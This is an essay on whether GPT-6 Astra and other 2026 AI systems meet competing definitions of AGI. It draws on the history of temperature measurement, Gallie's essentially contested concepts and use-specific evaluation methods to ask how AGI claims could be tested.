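Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made their case in a comment in the journal Nature. According to Erika Johnson, who described it for the university, they think general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. No person is always right or has mastered every subject, so they don't demand that of a machine. They don't demand a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

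1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because few people reach it.

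The argument's weak point is the idea that we can judge machines by the same evidence we use for people. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's other abilities, but much weaker evidence of a machine's if its abilities are as uneven as GPT-5's.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility in the real world, partly because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. They also argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could also do it with new photographs, but few would credit them with abstract reasoning. In a more recent experiment, people and language models often gave news sources similar reliability ratings, but when the evidence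 was thin, people tended to withhold judgment and the models gave confident answers.

That experiment supports better tests more than distrust of testing, because the researchers found the difference by watching what the models did when the evidence was thin. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, but Legg and Hutter score an agent only on its performance, regardless of what goes on inside it.

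Two other replies concern definitions. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that the four academics never seriously define intelligence, and that the Turing test cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. If intelligence is something beyond performance, no test of performance could detect it. That is a claim about what intelligence is, and nothing that happened in 2026 bears on it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the academics for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a model could have general intelligence in the sense that an ordinary person does and still fall far short of what companies promise as AGI.

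### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang's March claim used a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied "I think it's now", but pointed out that Fridman had said a billion and had not said "forever" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He had in mind an app that an AI agent might make briefly popular. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

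Soon afterwards, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AI had reached AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He did not say what the percentage measured, but he expected that within a couple of years an AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

At the Astra launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI's launch materials did not claim that AGI had arrived, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra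 revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Three days later, Huang dropped his hedges and wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence, and his post gave none.

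Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Khlaaf's objection fits the September announcements well. Huang's March claim was modest, but people could check it by looking for a billion-dollar company that an AI had started and run. In September he named no condition that Astra had met, so nobody could show that he was wrong. Brockman's earlier description at least allows a rough check. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. Both tests are meant to be difficult, but those scores are hard to reconcile with being able to do "almost any" task.

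### The AGI Society looks for a test

On September 10, 2026, the AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. According to the report, neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The report therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including Turing's game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test and DeepMind's levels. It also covers Atari games, robots and self-driving cars.

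Its main finding is that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain.

Astra would probably do well, but a researcher would have to run the game to find out. Results from earlier GPT models are a poor substitute, since the scores Jones and Bergen reported varied widely with the model and its instructions.

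We can't determine whether Astra is AGI by counting how many of these tests it passes, because the tests measure different things. For example, a language model's inability to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen is evidence that it isn't AGI only if AGI must be able to do physical work.

### One system, five definitions

Here is how Astra fares under five definitions, on results published by December 2026:

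| Definition of AGI | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work | 59.3% on a test of office tasks and 41.4% on automated workflows. Met the staff standard on none of Epoch AI's tasks. | Not shown, and the evidence leans against it |
| ARC Prize: learns every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do | Near-perfect or 62.7% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness | Not shown beyond one kind of game |
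| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | High scores in many fields, but no agreed list of tasks and few comparisons with skilled adults | Cannot be decided yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | No published score. GPT-5 got 57%. | Not measured |
| Eddy Chen and colleagues: broad ability at expert level, as in individual people | 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had already qualified, in their view. | Met, if the earlier models met it |

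Astra's release changed nothing under the last definition, because its proponents had already concluded in early 2026 that AGI had arrived. It changed a great deal under the ARC Prize definition, but not enough to qualify as AGI. Someone who wanted to defend Brockman could make a respectable case using Eddy Chen and colleagues' definition. The argument would then be about whether meeting that definition should count as AGI.

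The charter gives OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and OpenAI also has its own test of paid work, GDPval. It published no GDPval score for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) reported in late October. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) is right that this omission does not disprove AGI, and that a high score would not have proved it. But OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era" without publishing a result for Astra on GDPval, the closest of its own tests to its definition.

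The table supports the critics' claim that "AGI has arrived" has no agreed meaning, but not the claim that AGI is untestable in principle. The row for Hendrycks and colleagues is empty because nobody has published the score, though evaluators could produce one with existing tests. Filling the row for Morris and colleagues would take much more work, but that work consists of choosing tasks and testing people.

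### Ten tasks and a bet

On December 30, 2024, long before Astra, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and noted skeptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and both accept that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

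- Four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults. The AI must follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and do the same with a new novel. It must write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts. It must also learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- Two require an expert's ability. The AI must write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
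- Four would stretch the most able people. With little or no human help, the AI must write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries. It must also convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI manages eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. A panel that both men accept will judge. Each task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and using ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics so that the bet would not depend on hardware.

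Unlike the September announcements, this test has tasks and a threshold that two people who disagree about AI fixed before anyone knew the result. But words such as "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber" leave a lot to the judges' discretion, so a different panel might reach a different verdict.

The test is also far too hard to define human-level ability. Only six of the tasks are below the level of the most able people, so passing eight requires at least two of the hardest four, which almost no human could do. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but a system that fails might still be as general as most people.

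*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, makes a similar complaint and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and after Huang's post he pointed to the ten tasks instead. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. But the tasks are older than the definition, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra.

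On launch day, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The panel has not ruled, and Marcus is a party to the bet. Astra may be closest to succeeding at the video-game task, given how well it plays games it has never seen, though the ARC games are simple and never require quick reactions.

### What the mathematical proofs add

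Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

This weakens an argument that Quattrociocchi and colleagues made earlier in the year. They dismissed AI solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly on the grounds that a problem may stay unsolved only because few people have tried it. That objection doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, which many mathematicians have tried to solve. They also argued that the models were quickly searching and recombining known techniques. That may be true of the new proof too, but it is true of many human proofs, and it no longer seems a strong reason to call the ability narrow.

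The proof also weakens AI Now's complaint that the evidence consists of closed-ended questions. No answer key existed, so the system cannot have learned the answer from its training data. But mathematicians had stated precisely what would count as a solution, and a computer could confirm that the proof met that standard. Much other work, such as deciding which result in a dataset is worth reporting, has no such standard. In Epoch AI's tests, the models were weakest at that kind of judgment.

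The AGI Society reports that a more capable internal OpenAI model found the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The discovery is therefore not evidence that Astra is AGI. It does count toward a claim that OpenAI's "systems" are AGI, as the plural in the charter would allow, but then every weakness has to be assessed for the same collection of systems. Astra's work is relevant to the Marcus–Brundage task of converting proofs, but the two men later clarified that the task requires 20 successes in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and this was only one proof.

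The proof is evidence of depth in one field, which some definitions of AGI barely count. GPT-5 already had all ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for mathematics, so a system that solved every open problem in the subject would score no higher in that category.

### How experts responded

Forrester thinks that AGI has arrived and is barely competent. Musser notes that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, had already argued that it had arrived in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. According to The Next Web, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not there yet. Marcus called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. Forrester quotes him accusing Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

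Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, holds the view closest to Khlaaf's. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she objects to the charter's definition because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against. That goes too far, because without a stable definition no one can say that Astra falls short either.

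Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a prediction that others can check. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One confirmed example would be enough to show that Walsh is right to doubt that Astra has matched all human abilities. Eddy Chen and colleagues would not be persuaded by such an example, because they would say that every intelligent adult also fails at something a child finds easy.

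## Is it too early to test for AGI, or will the idea always be too vague?

People who agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do still disagree about whether it is AGI. One explanation is that the science of intelligence is young and the question will eventually become answerable. Another is that the idea of AGI is too vague for any research to settle the question.

### Three reasons to wait

The objection that it is too early to test for AGI combines three complaints, and the AI systems of 2026 have seriously weakened only one of them.

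One complaint is that nobody has a theory of intelligence that establishes what a test should measure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that AI evaluations rely on improvised metrics "not grounded in a coherent theory". The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn offers some support for putting theory first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he argued that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have quantitative methods for testing it. Better AI systems don't resolve this complaint, because high scores don't provide the missing theory.

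Another complaint is that there is no system to test. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AI was once so far from AGI that the exact definition hardly mattered. In the early 2000s, "general" only had to distinguish an imagined future system from programs that could read zip codes or filter spam. In 2023 Morris and colleagues still knew of no general system above the lowest level of their scale. Now Astra arguably meets at least one definition of AGI, though it falls short of others. Lacking a system was never a strong reason to put off designing a test, since Turing described his game in 1950, decades before any program could play it well.

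The remaining complaint is that the idea of AGI is still being formed. Aguilera Briones describes this as the standard reading of the disagreement, and rejects it. Melanie Mitchell comes closest to holding it. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), she reports that AI researchers hotly debate whether AGI "means anything coherent at all". She looks to long-term scientific study, rather than media debates or intuition, to settle what it means. She told Science Friday that she dislikes the term, partly because it assumes that people have something like general intelligence. Long-term study might therefore show that nothing matches the idea.

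Majumdar's claim that AGI is undecidable doesn't belong with these complaints, because a proof would not become less true with time.

### Thermometers came before the theory

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature before they had a theory of it. The book is not about AI, but it is a good reply to anyone who wants a theory of general intelligence before testing for it.

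In about 1593 Galileo built a thermoscope, which showed that air expands when it warms but had no scale. The physician Santorio Santorio added one in about 1610 and used the device to study fevers, according to *Activation and Alignment* (2026). More than 200 years after that, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature based on a theory of heat engines.

In between, scientists had a circular problem. They could not observe temperature directly, so they inferred it from the height of a liquid in a tube. This required a rule connecting height to temperature, which nobody could check without already knowing the temperature. Evaluators who infer general ability from benchmark scores have the same problem.

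Different liquids also gave different answers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces readings from three thermometers set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 25° | 22° | 5° |
| 50° | 44° | 26° |
| 75° | 70° | 57° |
| 100° | 100° | 100° |

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test. When his air thermometer read 350°, one mercury thermometer read 360.5° and another 354°. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3° of each other. This showed that air thermometers were more consistent, not that they gave the true temperature.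 Regnault still used mercury thermometers for a small correction inside his air apparatus, where their errors made little difference.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People trusted early thermoscopes because the readings roughly matched how hot or cold things felt, but the readings later showed that these feelings were sometimes wrong. Scientists also learned to distinguish how hot something is from how much heat it contains.

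Tests of AI have already refined the idea of intelligence in a similar way. Turing's game showed that a machine can seem human while giving little evidence of reasoning, and GPT-5's profile showed that one can excel at mathematics without being able to store new memories. If researchers had waited for a complete theory before testing, they would have had fewer facts to build it from.

### Where the comparison breaks down

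Chang's history doesn't show that every vague idea will become measurable. Early thermometers disagreed about the numbers, but mercury and alcohol thermometers would usually agree about which of two baths was hotter. Zhu found that AI capability benchmarks also agree to some extent about which systems are more capable. But to claim that a system is AGI, we need to know its level of capability as well as its rank, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give very different levels for GPT-5.5.

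Regnault's method would not resolve this because, according to the NYU notes, it gives no clear verdict if each type of thermometer agrees with itself but not with the others. Similarly, ARC's games and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains could both become perfectly repeatable and still give different verdicts on the same system. Agreement between types of instrument also mattered in the history of thermometry. When scientists rejected Josiah Wedgwood's method of measuring very high temperatures by the shrinkage of clay, the alternatives were no better established than his. The NYU notes quote Chang as saying that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

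Thermometers also had fixed points, which were hard to establish. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo explains that the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, after which it reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a more reliable standard from steam at a set pressure. Tests of AGI could likewise use a carefully chosen sample of people as a fixed point, as Burnell and colleagues propose. But whether to compare a machine with an average adult or a leading expert depends on the purpose of the comparison, whereas anyone who followed the steam procedure got nearly the same result, whatever they wanted the thermometer for.

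The most serious difference is that a system with a jagged profile may have no single level of general ability for the tests to agree on, whereas Regnault assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with poverty, which some philosophers think has too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing part of its meaning. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardized but the meaning of quality of life cannot.

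One reply is that epistemic iteration works "for all measurements", including tests of people's sense of smell, as Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements*. But those tests concern one fairly narrow ability. How efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games is also fairly narrow, so the comparison with temperature suits it well. AGI as a whole looks broader, more like quality of life.

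### A destination that blurs on approach

AGI may also seem vaguer than it used to because AI has come closer to it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared it to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that becomes less clear as the driver gets closer. A driver leaving Chicago only has to head west, but near the coast has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose.

An undated forum post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same argument using the example of a holiday in New York, where the travelers eventually have to choose a theater and seats. It concludes that we must be very close to AGI because people disagree so widely over whether it has arrived. A commenter replied that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this does not show it is about to happen.

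The commenter is right that disagreement alone is weak evidence. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, when no machine was close to meeting most of them. The current disagreement about particular machines is better evidence, because it means some definitions have been met or nearly met.

Toner explains that the definitions are not all met at once because AI's abilities are uneven. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have satisfied most definitions at about the same time. Suppose AGI involves four abilities, and machines reach human level in them in years 1, 3, 5 and 12. Someone who requires most of the abilities will announce AGI in year 5, and someone who requires all four will wait until year 12.

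Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks we are now inside it. She recommends naming specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, and expects that in ten years talk of reaching AGI will seem misguided. Irving's comparison leaves room for more optimism, since finer definitions might help with AGI as a street map helps a driver who has reached the Bay Area. But we would still have to choose which of the related ideas to test for.

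### Gallie's championship

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about words are endless but reasonable. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a game like skittles whose championship has no points or judges. The champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each has supporters who argue, with good evidence, that theirs is the way to play. No general rule could rank an excellent fast team against an excellent accurate one. Gallie's real examples include art, democracy and social justice.

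He gives seven conditions for such a concept. AGI meets most of them fairly well:

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept names a valued achievement | Yes, when companies announce it. Less clearly when researchers use it only to describe a system. |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including breadth, skill, learning and autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first and OpenAI's charter puts work first. |
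| Circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Many people dropped physical work as robotics fell behind. |
| Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and argues for its own use | Often |
| All sides accept the authority of one original example | Doubtful. Most point to human intelligence, but Gopnik denies that it is general. |
| Competition between uses plausibly improves the achievement | Possibly. Burnell and colleagues' plan addresses faults in earlier proposals. |

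Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, where one word covers several ideas that people only need to tell apart. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that "intelligence" may be such a word. It distinguishes "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from "human-level" intelligence, which performs as well as ours. If that is right, we could end the dispute by giving each idea its own name.

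Separate names would end much of the argument, since few people dispute that Astra plays ARC's games efficiently. But people would probably still argue over which achievement deserves the prestige and regulation that come with the name AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and others, 2024) attributes this disagreement to conflicting values and calls the lack of an agreed definition a feature of the subject.

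Gallie's account also shows how to avoid the problem. He suspected that no purely descriptive concept could be essentially contested, and he contrasted his examples with scientific theories, most of which eventually suffer a "definite or judicial knock-out". So AGI is open to endless dispute to the extent that people use the word to praise a system. "Completes 90% of the tasks on this list" is purely descriptive, and researchers can settle whether it is true. We should not rely too heavily on Gallie's exact conditions, however, because *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021), a dissertation on his idea, finds that the idea's obscurity has led to very different interpretations.

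A contested concept can still have tests. Medical schools must decide whether a trainee is competent even though doctors dispute what competence is. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, advise schools to state their working definition, keep it open to revision and treat pass marks as "defensible commitments, not discovered truths".

### Judging the definitions

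Aguilera Briones's paper, which appeared in June 2026, applies Gallie's idea to AGI without claiming that all seven conditions hold. Because the definitions value different achievements, it proposes a procedure for judging them:

1. Group them by what they count as an achievement, and choose one example from each group.
2. Rate each example as low, partial or high on five questions. Can people turn it into a test with a result they would agree on? Does it require breadth? Does it say whether the system must act on its own? Does it specify the standard of comparison? Will it mean the same thing over time?
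3. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule.
4. Apply the definitions to a particular claim that AGI has arrived, and show how the verdict depends on the choice.

The paper does not add up the ratings, since a total would hide the disagreements.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
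|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition gets a high rating for stability, so none is a safe basis for a law or contract that has to last. The ratings also depend on what the definitions are for, which here is settling public claims. Someone who only wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes gives false alarms.

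Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. The high testability rating for the profile of mental abilities seems generous, since the profile's scores depend on graders' judgment. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that the criteria are a choice of values, and discloses a professional interest in governments adopting the paper's advice. Anyone can rerun the procedure with other ratings, which makes this less worrying than a company certifying its own product.

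Events have so far matched the paper's prediction that better AI alone would not end the dispute. Its verdict on learning efficiency relied on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. AI systems then got near-perfect scores on that test and its successor, but the dispute continued. A few months is too short a time to tell whether the dispute will never end or is only slow to settle, since scientists took more than two centuries to make the idea of temperature precise.

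### Replacing a test after a machine passes it

ARC Prize has already released two successors to its original test and plans another. To a skeptic, this suggests that the tests never measured anything, since passing one never counts as reaching AGI.

The history of temperature measurement shows that replacing an instrument can be normal. A mercury thermometer is useless below about −40°C, where mercury freezes. Scientists still treated lower temperatures as real, and they measured them with other instruments, which they checked against each other. The French physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical one to measure mercury's freezing point, and all of them gave about −40°C. Researchers could check AI tests in a similar way by giving the same models the old test and the new one, and seeing whether the rankings agree where neither test is saturated.

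NYU's *Inventing Temperature* distinguishes two kinds of progress in Chang's account. In enrichment, scientists keep the old standard and add to it, as Santorio did when he put numbers on the thermoscope. In self-correction, they use a standard to find its own faults, as Regnault did with mercury. ARC Prize has done something like both. It added exploration to its puzzles and concluded that high scores on its older tests partly reflected training on similar puzzles.

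Aguilera Briones approves of how the foundation replaced its first test, because it announced the change publicly, gave reasons and applied it only to later results. But the paper gives the definition only a partial rating for stability, since scores on successive versions can't be compared directly. The check on rankings would only partly make up for this.

Repeated correction does not always succeed. The NYU notes compare it to Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess but can fail to settle on an answer if the first guess is poor. AI developers can also train a model for the test and benefit from its higher score, a problem that did not arise with thermometers.

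We can judge a replacement test partly by what its designers say about the old one. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess. After Deep Blue, they could explain their mistake, since the program could do nothing but play chess. ARC Prize can also say that its games leave out invention, and it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A replacement would be much more suspicious if its designers had promised that the old test would settle the matter, and then could not name anything the successful machine was unable to do.

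## What can be measured if there is no accepted test for AGI?

Law firms, hospitals and regulators have to decide what to do with AI systems whether or not anyone agrees on what AGI is. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these decisions don't require a verdict on AGI. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it isn't obvious when someone has built it. They think no level of capability will bring sudden effects, because people need a long time to turn new abilities into products and change how they work. In their view, a company's declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on.

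Microsoft and OpenAI's old contract was an exception only because the two companies had written AGI into it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI won't have sudden effects is a forecast, and the strongest challenge to it is fully automated AI research, the milestone that Toner suggests watching for. If AI began to speed up its own development, its effects might arrive faster than those of earlier technologies. Even then, the useful evidence would be how much research AI was doing, which people can measure without deciding whether it is AGI.

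### Testing for a stated use

Narayanan warns in a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, want evaluators to start from real use, as evaluators of drugs and cars do. Drug companies run trials in stages before selling a drug, and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. What is measured can also change. Car safety once meant preventing driver error, later came to include protecting passengers, and in Europe now also covers pedestrians and cyclists.

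AI evaluators could compare a model's benchmark results with what happens after its release. If the model's code works but programmers often misunderstand it, the next round of tests should check whether people can understand the code. Weidinger and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state very specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let users, data annotators and experts from other fields help choose them. A specific goal lets outsiders see when a system has failed to reach it.

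*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example, with invented results, of testing an AI system for a stated use. An Ontario law firm wants the system to draft memos on two employment questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee is due. A lawyer will review every memo. Before testing, the firm decides that at most 3% of reviewed memos may have a serious defect, such as a missing key case, and that none may cite a source nobody can find. It collects 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the AI's drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo should cite. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the system's search results.

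| Request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

In the second row, 1% of the final memos were defective, but 200 requests are too few to rule out a true defect rate above 3%. The firm can use the system for ordinary termination-clause requests and reject it for notice periods, without deciding whether the model is good at law in general.

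This kind of evidence is expensive, and it does not cover other offices or new versions of the model, which developers release often. Reynolds answers that the firm can reuse its requests, lists and scoring rules, and retest only what an update has changed. A firm that cannot afford the full study can run a smaller one and authorize the model to do less.

In 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Reliability here is a property of the agent, not of the test. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. If one always fails at the same 10%, staff can learn to do those tasks themselves, but if the other fails at random, someone has to check all of its work.

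An average score can hide changes in the scores on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the average score typically changed by only 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions typically changed by 6.8 points, some up and some down.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want outsiders to check what companies report. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors use Google's claim about its agents to stress the importance of independent evaluation.

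### When sound results do not add up

Reynolds argues that two sound results, such as a developer's benchmark score and someone else's study of human review, often cannot be combined, even though doing so would be cheaper. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on it. The product might still overlook a controlling case in 20% of requests. Neither study tested for that, so a fifth of the final memos could be defective even though both studies were right.

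Companies advertised that their legal research tools did not invent content because the tools drew on trusted databases. Researchers tested two of the leading tools and found invented content in more than 17% of answers.

The calculation can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and the same requests. In an invented example, a weak system produces 40 defective drafts out of 100, mostly with fake citations, and reviewers catch 38 of them. A stronger system produces only 10, but these omit important cases, which are harder to notice, and reviewers catch 7. Overall, reviewers catch 45 of 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that 90% to each system predicts that reviewers will miss four defects from the weak system and one from the strong one, but they actually miss two from the weak system and three from the strong one. The calculation works only if, once we know whether a draft is defective,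 the system's benchmark score doesn't help predict the outcome of review.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A benchmark score might carry over better if evaluators described tasks and systems in the same units. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in April 2026. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped to design the anytime test. The new method has four steps:

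1. Define the scales. There are 18, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on.
2. Rate the questions. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.
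3. Find each model's abilities. The researchers gave all the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more of something else. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. Predict new results. For each model, a simple program learns from the ratings which questions that model gets right. Once GPT-4o has rated a new question, the program estimates the model's chance of success without running it.

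Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

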